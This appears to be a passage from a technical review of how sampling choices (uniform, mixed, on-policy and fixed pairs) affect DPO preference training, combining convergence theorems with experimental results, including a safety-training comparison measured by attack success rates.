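Shi and colleagues analyse DPO with one prompt and a finite list of answers, each with its own logit. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and every step uses the exact gradient, averaged over all pairs and labels. They define a pair's error as the difference between its true reward gap and its margin.

If the sampler draws both answers uniformly from the list, every pair's error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes a roughly constant fraction of the error. Shi and colleagues prove that uniform sampling can't converge faster than linearly when there are three answers with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1. A mixed sampler, which depends on the current policy, converges quadratically, with an error of at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform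 sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. The uniform bound needs 29 steps to get that low.

The difference comes from the sigmoid. DPO's gradient depends on errors in preference probabilities, but the errors that have to disappear are errors in rewards. The sigmoid's slope converts one into the other, and it falls from 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 to 0.197 at a gap of 1. Under uniform sampling, no single learning rate suits all pairs. If the sampler instead picks each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope, all errors shrink at the same rate. The right learning rate then removes them in one step, except for a remainder proportional to their square. The inverse slope at a gap z is

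$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

and the mixed sampler follows from this formula. The constant 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one answer from a distribution tilted towards high rewards and the other from one tilted towards low rewards. Since the true rewards are unknown, the usable version tilts by the policy's implicit rewards.

The mixed sampler differs from ordinary on-policy sampling, which Shi and colleagues place in the same class as uniform sampling and sampling from the reference policy. Their theorem so gives on-policy data no advantage over fixed data, but on-policy data did better in their experiments with language models. After three iterations on two datasets, the win rates over the starting model were 73.3% and 79.0% with samples from the reference policy, 78.3% and 83.5% with on-policy samples, and 80.7% and 84.4% with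 the mixed sampler. Most of the gain therefore came from switching from reference-policy to on-policy samples, which makes no difference in the theory. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

Quadratic convergence also depends on a cancellation that small errors can disrupt. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal sampler picks the pair with the largest reward gap only 27% more often than a pair with equal rewards. When the gradient contains random noise of scale s, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls to about 14s after log(1/s) steps, provided s is below 1/576. They leave open how uniform sampling behaves with noise.

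Feng and colleagues' method, PILAF, uses the same identity to correct the direction of the gradient. The true objective, J, is the expected true reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. When both responses come from the current policy, DPO multiplies each pair's contribution to the gradient by roughly the sigmoid's slope at the pair's margin. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the policy already separates count for much less than they do in the gradient of J. In the theoretical version of PILAF, some of the pairs come from two modified copies of the policy, one tilted towards high implicit rewards and the other towards low ones. This makes a pair with a margin of 5 about 38 times as likely, relative to a tied pair, as it would be under the policy alone, which offsets the smaller slope.

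Feng and colleagues prove that, under PILAF, the expected DPO gradient points in the direction that increases J, apart from an error of second order in the difference between true and implicit reward gaps. The theorem allows responses to share parameters, unlike the model of one logit per answer. But the error is small only when the implicit rewards are already nearly right. At the first step they are all zero, so PILAF reduces to ordinary on-policy sampling, and a pair with a true reward gap of 4 contributes as if its gap were 1.9. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of steps. A separate large-sample result shows that PILAF's comparisons are most informative in the directions to which J is most sensitive, which is consistent with the saving in labelling costs that Feng and colleagues measured.

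### How often a good response appears

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim and colleagues work out when one gradient step makes a given response more likely. They compare two probabilities: P_true, the probability that the response beats the responses it is paired with, and P_policy, the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the same event. To first order,

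$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y)\,\big(P_{\text{true}}(y) - P_{\text{policy}}(y)\big)$$

where p(y) is how often the response appears in the data. The full formula also contains the squared sensitivity of the response's log-probability to the parameters.

Suppose a response wins 80% of its comparisons, but the policy's implicit rewards predict a win rate of only 60%. The training step raises the response's probability, and the expected increase is 200 times as large if the response appears in the data 20% of the time instead of 0.1%. Sampling a good response more often therefore strengthens the signal while the policy underestimates its win rate. Once the predicted rate reaches 80%, the signal is zero however often the response is sampled, and if the prediction rises to 90%, the step lowers the response's probability. The theorem covers both preferred and rejected responses,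 so the step also sharply lowers the probability of a bad response that the policy often writes.

The formula leaves out how updating on one response changes the probability of others. In an experiment with a language model, a training step on a single pair made the positive response more likely, as predicted, but also made a similar response outside the pair more likely. After a step on the whole dataset, many positive responses were less likely than before. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop, known as likelihood displacement, partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

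They then study best-of-K sampling in a model where each response is a single number. The policy is a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. Each pair contains the best of K samples and a single random sample. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times the average distance between the two. If the policy's mean is several standard deviations from the target, the best of many samples lies far out towards the target, so the bound grows. If the mean is already on target, the best samples cluster around it and are on average about 0.80 standard deviations from a random sample, compared with 1.13 between two random samples, so the bound shrinks. (For two random samples, the paper lists a bound half as large as its own general formula gives, which makes best-of-K look better than it is.) The curvature of the loss follows the same pattern. Choosing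 the best of many samples should therefore help most while the policy is far from its target, although an upper bound cannot show that the gradient stays large there.

The convergence theorem for this model shows that the policy approaches the target under any sampling distribution, as long as every response has some chance of appearing and each round reaches its exact minimum. With β = 0.1 and an initial standard deviation of 1, ten rounds reduce the distance to the target to 0.5% of its initial value and the spread of the responses to 7%.

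### When the positives stay fixed

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines what the positives and negatives each contribute. If the positives are independent draws from a distribution π₊ and the negatives from π₋, the exact minimum of the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The proof sets the derivative of the average loss to zero and does not need the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the positive and negative examples are drawn independently. This holds when people write the positives and the policy writes the negatives, but not when a judge decides which of two samples is the positive. For example, suppose a policy writes A and B equally often and the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time. The exact minimum of the DPO loss multiplies the odds of A against B by 4^(1/β), while the formula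 gives 3.4^(1/β).

The paper concludes that the quality of the positives matters most. The formula alone doesn't imply this, because the distributions of positives and negatives enter it symmetrically. A small change in the negatives can have a large effect, even for a rare response. If a response makes up 1% of both the positives and the negatives, its probability under the reference policy is multiplied by 1, before normalisation. If it makes up 2% of the negatives instead, the factor at β = 0.1 is about 0.001.

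The experiments provide better support. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and the starting model's was 12.7 per cent.

| Positive, negative | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best, high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best, medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
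| Best, low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best, worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High, worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium, worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low, worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the positive moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the negative. Better positives also widen the quality gap between positives and negatives when the negatives stay the same, so further runs separated the two effects. Better positives added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons where the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the positives were identical. Per point of reward, the quality of the positives had roughly five to nine times the effect of the gap.

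The same paper analyses a form of online DPO in which the positives are fixed and the negatives always come from the current policy. For small β, the expected gradient is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

DPO with negatives always sampled from the current policy is supervised training on the positives plus a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy. The proof replaces the DPO weight σ(−m), where m is the margin, with its linear approximation near m = 0, ½ − m/4. The constant ½ produces the supervised (SFT) term, as in SPIN's first step, but here it does so at every step because the negatives always come from the current policy. The −m/4 term produces the penalty.

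In this approximation, the gradient vanishes when the SFT gradient and the penalty balance, not merely because the policy has moved away from the reference policy. If the penalty is weak, this balance is close to SPIN's fixed point. The theorem thus supports the claim that the signal lasts until the policy matches the quality of the positives, but it concerns fresh negatives, not fresh positives. The approximation fails at large margins. At a margin of 2 it gives a weight of zero instead of 0.12, and beyond that the weight becomes negative. A small β does not prevent this in long responses, because their log-probabilities can change by tens of units.

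Online DPO and continued SFT on the same positives gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. Their AlpacaEval win rates were 19.0% and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2, and 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback. But ordinary DPO with the worst responses as fixed negatives beat both on several other tests. On UltraFeedback it scored 77.4% on IFEval, compared with 74.5% for online DPO and 74.1% for SFT, and 62.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 58.0% and 57.1%. So these negatives contribute something that supervised training on the positives lacks.

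Mixing in on-policy data had a larger effect than one would expect from the formula. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the positive examples were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Fewer labels through better coverage

The strongest theoretical argument for on-policy sampling is about labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by d numerical features. A policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts the weights. The paper assumes that the best policy has this form and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

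The constant C measures coverage. It is the largest factor, in any direction, by which the features vary more under the best policy than under the policy that supplies the samples. If C is 1, the samples are as informative as samples from the best policy, but if C is 1,000, their features barely vary in some direction that matters. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies' weights.

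Their lower bound applies to DPO and every other method that learns from labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, reaching an error of ε in the weights takes on the order of C/ε² labels, so halving the error takes four times as many. The proof constructs a starting policy that rarely produces informative comparisons, and a set of possible best policies that are hard to distinguish using its samples.

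On-policy DPO draws a new batch from the policy after each round. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error after a round is at most C divided by the batch size, where C now depends on how far the policy was from the best one before the round. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, which lowers C for the next batch. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The table illustrates it with invented numbers, where C is e^(2r) at distance r and each batch is large enough to leave a squared distance of about 0.0099 times C.

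| Batch | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, the same formula would give a distance of 1, and reaching 0.12 would take about 266 batches. With more on-policy batches, the distance levels off near 0.11 because the labels in each batch are noisy, and only a larger batch can reduce it further. In general, on-policy DPO needs on the order of C · log(R/ε) or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger, where R bounds the initial distance. The factor for high precision, 1/ε², is therefore no longer multiplied by C, the factor for poor initial coverage.

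The first batch still has to be large enough to overcome that initial coverage, so good answers that the starting policy almost never writes remain a problem. Even in a favourable case with ten features, the explicit factors in the required batch size multiply to roughly 280,000 times C. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the need for labels grows, but not for estimating how many a real run requires.

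The accompanying summarisation experiment does not test the saving in labels. On-policy DPO did better over five rounds than DPO did with five passes over the first round's pairs, but it also used five times as many labels.

In this model, a mixture of on-policy and other data works better than purely on-policy data. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough, whatever the value of C, if half of each batch comes from the policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature. Constructing that distribution requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

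### When repeated sampling concentrates the policy

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and every response can appear, DPO's exact minimum does not depend on how often each response appears. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared error instead of the log-sigmoid loss, and they extend the analysis to DPO. There is one prompt, and the probability P_ij that answer i beats answer j is known for every pair. If both answers come from a distribution μ, the exact minimum is

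$$\pi(i)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp(w_i/\beta), \qquad w_i = \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

where w_i is the average win rate of answer i against the sampled answers. Sampling can therefore change which answer comes out on top. An answer that narrowly beats every other answer may rank below one that crushes the weak ones, if the sampler mostly produces weak answers.

The choice of sampling distribution also changes how concentrated the policy becomes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and both beat C 99% of the time. A's win rate then exceeds B's by 0.1 times the share of samples that are not C. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the odds of A against B are 1.2 to 1 when 80% of the samples are C, and 2.6 to 1 when 5% are. As the policy produces C less often, the comparison between A and B has more influence. This strengthens the signal, as in the results on sampling quality,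 but also makes the policy less varied.

Chen and colleagues then repeat the update. In each round, a fraction λ of the samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. A parameter α controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0, where the reference stays fixed, to 1, where it is reset to the current policy every round.

In the simplest case, there are two answers, A and B, with equal probability under the original reference policy. A beats B 80% of the time, and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference policy, the probability of A settles at 95%. With α = 0.5, it settles at 99.75%. With α = 1, the log-odds of A grow by 3 every round and its probability approaches 1. Chen and colleagues prove a similar collapse for any number of answers with a sufficiently consistent ranking. When α is below 1, the policy never reaches certainty, but it gets closer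 as λ/(β(1 − α)) increases. Starting from a more varied reference policy does not prevent the concentration.

If preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the policy may never settle. Let each of three answers beat the next with probability ½ + a. The uniform policy is then unstable, and nearby policies oscillate around it, if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 80% wins, a fixed reference policy and only on-policy samples, training oscillates when β is below about 0.17. A separate theorem guarantees convergence in this example when β is above 0.26, because each round then brings any two policies closer together. Oscillation is more likely with a moving reference policy, where it occurs at α = 0.9 when β is below 0.40. Mixing in fixed data reduces the risk of oscillation.

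Chen and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating the update, without training a language model, on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of four answers they kept contained cycles, and even that number depends partly on their method of comparing each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness.

In real training, the problem is at most mild over a few rounds. In chat experiments for the coverage study, Kim and colleagues ran REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and resets its reference policy every round. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and had fallen to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracts the reward already learned was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

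### What the assumptions leave out

The table sorts the results by the claim they support and the kind of pair they concern.

| Result | Claim it supports | Source of the responses | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Faster optimisation | Both from mixed samplers | One logit per answer | Exact or slightly noisy gradient |
| Feng and colleagues | Better direction; fewer labels in large samples | Both from the policy or tilted copies | Shared | Expected gradient; large samples |
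| Kim and colleagues, *Sampling Quality* | Stronger signal for frequent responses | Any; best-of-K in the normal model | No effects between responses | Expected gradient |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Lasting signal until the policy nears the positives | Fixed positives, negatives from the policy | Shared | Expected gradient |
| Kim and colleagues, *Coverage Improvement* | Fewer labels | Both from the policy | Weights on fixed features | Finite samples |
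| Chen and colleagues | None; shows risks of iteration | Both from the policy or a mixture | One logit per answer | Known preferences |

None of these theorems compares positives sampled from the current policy with fixed ones while keeping the negatives the same. The best-of-K model comes closest, but it draws both responses from the policy, and the judge can still label the best sample as the negative.

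The assumptions behind the convergence results also exclude much of the gradient loss that resampling is meant to prevent. Shi and colleagues assume that no true reward gap exceeds 1, so at the optimum every margin is at most 1 and every weight is at least 0.27. In the coverage theorem, larger rewards multiply the batch size by a factor of about 55 when β times R is 1 and about 160,000 when it is 3. A verifier that always prefers correct solutions violates any such bound, because no finite reward gap gives a preference probability of 1, so the pairs it labels can still saturate. The coverage theorem also assumes that the best policy's answers vary in every feature. This excludes policies whose answers have become nearly identical, where preference variance is low.

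The coverage theorem allows responses to share parameters only through fixed features, while a real network's features change during training. PILAF's theorem covers networks with changing features, but it doesn't show that a DPO step raises the probability of a positive example.

Errors in the judge change the policy that training converges to. At β = 0.1, if the judge overrates one kind of answer by half a point of reward, the odds of that kind of answer under the optimal policy are multiplied by e⁵, or about 150. A more efficient sampler only helps training reach this policy sooner.

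The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, and a uniform sampler would produce almost nothing but gibberish. In practice, Shi and colleagues therefore sample from the policy instead, which their convergence theorem does not cover. Length can also worsen coverage. If the best policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by only 0.05, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely. The largest such ratio is an upper limit on C. C may be far smaller, but nobody can calculate it for a language model.

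## Experiments comparing fixed and policy-sampled positives

Most experiments on resampling replace both responses in each pair, so they do not isolate the effect of resampling the positive. In these experiments, models that could already write good answers generally learned most from their own new samples, while weak models often did better with stored answers from other, mostly stronger models.

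### When the best answers are rare

In 2024, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* examined how the benefit of new samples depends on how often the reference policy produces the best responses. One test used ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward. The reward was highest for responses the reference policy rarely produced in one version, and for responses it often produced in the other. The policy generated several responses and learned to imitate the best one. Training used no negatives, so only the positives could become outdated.

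The researchers kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how often the policy generated new ones. Frequent sampling in small batches worked better in both versions of the experiment, but infrequent sampling did much more harm when the best responses were initially rare.

They found the same pattern in language models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Frequent sampling sped up learning when the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, but hardly mattered when the reward favoured answers close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens.

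Suppose a policy's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 40. The shortest of eight samples is about 57 tokens below the average, and training on it makes the next eight samples shorter. A fixed set sampled from the starting policy contains almost no answers below 80 tokens, however long training continues. But if the ideal length is 200 tokens, the fixed set already has plenty of good examples.

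Lowering the probability of negatives also helped, even without new samples. On the same fixed pairs, DPO learned to write short answers much better than plain fine-tuning on the positives. The two methods did about equally well when the ideal length was the average length. On-policy DPO, which newly samples both responses, combined the benefits of new samples and negatives. It learned faster and reached better results than DPO on fixed pairs, but again only when the best answers were initially rare.

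The researchers also recorded log-probabilities during DPO on fixed pairs. With a small Pythia model and the AlpacaFarm preference data, both positives and negatives became less likely. With Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, the positives became more likely. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and to UltraFeedback's more varied responses, since some of its pairs contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. In the ten-token problem, the positives became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many, even though the reference policy had written both responses in each pair.

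### Old and new samples from one model

In many comparisons, the fixed answers come from other models, so they differ from the policy's answers in quality and style as well as age. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this problem because even their offline run used pairs generated by the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their other runs kept the same prompts and the same reward model or verifier, but sampled both responses in each pair, not just the positive, from a more recent policy.

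Sampling at every step improved on the offline run much more for user requests than for mathematics. On AlpacaEval, it led by 22 points even when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge. GRPO, which also samples at every step but uses a different loss, scored only 0.6 points below online DPO on Math500. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, GRPO scored 8 points below online DPO but 22 points above offline DPO. New samples therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

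The online advantage on user requests may partly reflect the amount of data. That training used only 1,000 prompts, and one pass through them took 32 steps. A full offline run of 1,500 steps therefore repeated the same pairs about 47 times, while the online run received new responses and labels on each pass. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting but does not give the offline run more data. The mathematics training drew on about 260,000 problems, so repetition was probably less of a problem there, and the online advantage was smaller.

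Online training also had side effects. After training on user requests, the model's Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. In the mathematics experiments, average next-token entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, fell substantially in every run that updated the generator during training. The offline run's entropy is not comparable because it was calculated on responses from the unchanged generator.

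The probability of the positives did not fall substantially in the mathematics runs. Adding an SFT term to the loss, a common remedy for such a fall, did not help. Using every combination of correct and incorrect responses instead of one random pair did not help either, which suggests that a shortage of pairs per prompt was not limiting training.

### Models that learned more from stored answers

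Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the better source of data depends on the model and its earlier training. They compared UltraFeedback's stored responses, which come from many models, with responses from the model being trained. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, labelled both kinds of data. The source changed for both the positive and the negative response in each pair.

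Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of static and on-policy data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Static | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
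| Static | Static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses than from stored ones. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia always did better with stored responses, although some of these differences were only a fraction of a point. Zephyr did best when trained on static data and then on-policy data, with a win rate 14 points higher than after two on-policy rounds.

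Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages, arguing that a model that has learned little about the judge's preferences first needs varied examples and later needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr.

Starting from the SFT model, Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose by 12.7 points after training on UltraFeedback, 5.4 on Llama's responses and 5.6 on its own. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the same three sources added 3.0, 8.6 and 12.5 points. In that second round, Llama's responses gave more than half of the advantage that Zephyr's own responses had over UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, Llama's responses did as well as Zephyr's own, with win rates of 37.0%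 and 36.9%. Sampling from the current policy can therefore explain at most part of the improvement.

They also propose a way to choose the data before training. PairRM compares stored responses with the policy's own responses to the same prompts, and training uses whichever kind wins more often. Llama's responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Over the five models and three starting points for each, the rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. (The formula printed with the scores gives the share won by the stored responses, but the scores and their interpretation only make sense as the share won by the policy.)

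The rule failed only for Zephyr after an on-policy round. PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses 58% of the time, yet static data improved the model more. In a length-controlled comparison, Zephyr's responses won only 46% of the time, so PairRM may have overrated longer answers. The rule's success also doesn't confirm the variety explanation, because the rule measures only which answers the judge prefers.

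These results may seem to contradict the earlier finding that new samples help most when the best answers are rare under the reference policy. The difference is probably that in the length experiments, the policy could always sample slightly shorter answers and so improve in small steps, whereas UltraFeedback contains answers that a weak model might need many rounds of sampling to reach, if it reached them at all.

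The effect of data order can also depend on the loss. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on static data, a further on-policy round raised its win rate to 40.6%. When they replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, the on-policy round lowered the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Stronger models' positives in safety training

Results differ for safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of seven or eight billion parameters on different pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers with the worst grade. The last column averages their results over the six models.

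| Positive | Negative | Basis for the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer | Model's own answer | Source | 64 | 56 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | Source | 56 | 52 | 53.8 |
| Larger model's answer | Model's own answer | Source | 50 | 62 | 54.8 |
| Human-preferred answer | Human-rejected answer | People | 27 | 25 | 25.7 |
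| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 26 | 17 | 28.3 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 30 | 5 | 22.2 |
| Model's own best answer | Model's own worst answer | Reward model | 16 | 3 | 14.3 |

Training on pairs in which the model wrote both answers gave the lowest attack success rate on every model. Pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own gave some of the highest rates. The choice of data made almost no difference on general benchmarks, where the researchers used UltraFeedback prompts instead.

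The two datasets with human-preferred answers have the same positives and differ only in the source of the negatives. Using the model's own answers as negatives raised the average attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%, so these results don't show that fixed positives caused the harm. Some of the model's answers may have been refusals that were safer than the positives they were paired with, since many of the human-preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are themselves unsafe. When GPT-4o wrote the positives, many pairs may have contained two refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal can then lower the probability of the other, as Razin and colleagues found in experiments on likelihood displacement.

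How the pairs are chosen also matters. When a reward model chose both responses, self-generated pairs beat pairs drawn from pools of several models by 8 and 14 points on average, but they beat direct pairing with GPT-4o or a larger model by about 40 points. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which the reward model also checks GPT-4o's answers against the model's own, but the full table of safety results omits it. Results for that version would help separate the effect of the positive's source from that of unchecked labels.

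### How separable pairs lose their signal

Wang and colleagues argue that when the two responses in a pair come from different sources, a model can learn to tell them apart by style without learning anything about safety. They trained a classifier to separate positives from negatives using a weighted sum of features (a linear classifier). When GPT-4o had written the positives, the classifier gave nearly all of them a score close to 1 and the model's own answers a score close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the model had written both responses.

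Across the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. If the responses in a pair are too easy to separate, a model can tell them apart by a superficial cue, and if they are too hard, the labels may be inconsistent or the differences irrelevant to safety. This is a correlation across a few ways of building datasets, so it does not show that changing separability alone would make a model safer.

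The training loss supports part of the argument. With GPT-4o's positives, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with self-generated pairs it declined slowly. In DPO, the loss determines the weight of a pair:

$$\sigma(-m) = 1 - e^{-\text{loss}} \le \text{loss}$$

An average loss of 0.01 therefore means the average weight is at most 0.01, about a fiftieth of its initial value. The pairs with GPT-4o's positives must have saturated quickly, yet the resulting models still complied with many harmful requests. A higher weight might not have helped, because it would have reinforced the same stylistic differences.

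The researchers couldn't identify the cue. With human-preferred positives, the attack success rate was 51%. Matching the average lengths of the positives and negatives gave 49%, removing formatting artefacts gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test requests, the standard error is about 5 points, so none of these changes clearly helped.

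The measure of attack success is also rather uncertain. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, some models only listed what such a script should do, but GPT-4o still gave these answers the worst grade. A cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no familiar refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of 11 models had the lowest attack success rate on five of the six models and tied with self-generated pairs on the sixth. The evidence that a model's own answers are the best source is therefore weaker than the evidence against direct pairing with stronger models.

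### Recipes that fix the pairs on purpose

Preference training can give good results with fixed positives from weak models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built fixed pairs from two weak models and used the larger model's answer as the positive. They compared this data with the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. The Tülu 3 data covers 271,000 prompts, with answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and scores from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000.

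Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but changed both responses and removed the judge. Training on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as positives and from the 1.5B version as negatives raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 3B model itself averaged 57.5, and generating its data took about 6% of the original computation. On another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the Qwen pairs gave 55.0 and that model's original preference data gave 54.8.

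DPO can train a model to write better answers than its positive examples because it learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair. Geng and colleagues tested this on a Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as positives and two-heading answers as negatives raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The model learned to add headings rather than to write three, which shows that DPO can greatly overshoot when more of a quality is not always better.

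They also prove a version of this effect for logistic regression. There, a model's accuracy depends on the cosine between its parameters and the correct ones. Call this cosine α₀ for the student, α_c for the teacher that supplies the positives and α_r for the weaker teacher. The useful part of the update is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

The useful part of the training signal can be positive even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves only if this part outweighs the errors in the teachers' labels that reinforce the student's own errors. In high dimensions, these reinforcing errors are usually small. The useful part also shrinks as the student improves. The same two teachers provide about eight times as much useful signal at α₀ = 0.5 as at α₀ = 0.95. The loss in this theorem has no DPO weight, so the result does not cover saturation.

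Geng and colleagues trained models on 21 datasets, one for every pair of seven Qwen models. Scores improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the positives were about as good as the starting model's answers, improving them further brought little benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the positives had a much stronger effect, but it used different data and tests.

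Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the positives, and a 32B or 14B model wrote the negatives. The log-probabilities of both the positives and the negatives fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

In another experiment, the starting policy supplied the positives. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The positives were on-policy only at the start, because the model never generated new ones. The gain of 0.4 points is also too small to be strong evidence.

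Other methods mix stored and new pairs. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) begin *SeRA* with a full round of training on stored pairs. In later rounds, they keep only the stored pairs with the highest margins and add pairs sampled from the latest policy, using its implicit rewards to choose the best and worst responses. They favour high-margin pairs because these are less likely to have ambiguous labels.

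### What else changes with the source

Freshness is rarely the only difference between two datasets, and the experiments also differ in what they record during training.

| Comparison | Response that changed source or age | Other important differences | Records of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, ten-token test | Positive | Few; total number of samples fixed | Reward, distance from the sampling policy |
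| Lanchantin and colleagues | Both | Number of distinct responses and labels | Positive log-probabilities, entropy, length |
| Sun and colleagues | Both | Answer quality and variety | Mainly final scores |
| Wang and colleagues | Positive, negative or both | Labelling method, quality, style | Loss |
| Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3 comparison | Both, from one fixed source to another | Quality gap, labelling method | Log-probabilities in the two failed Qwen runs |

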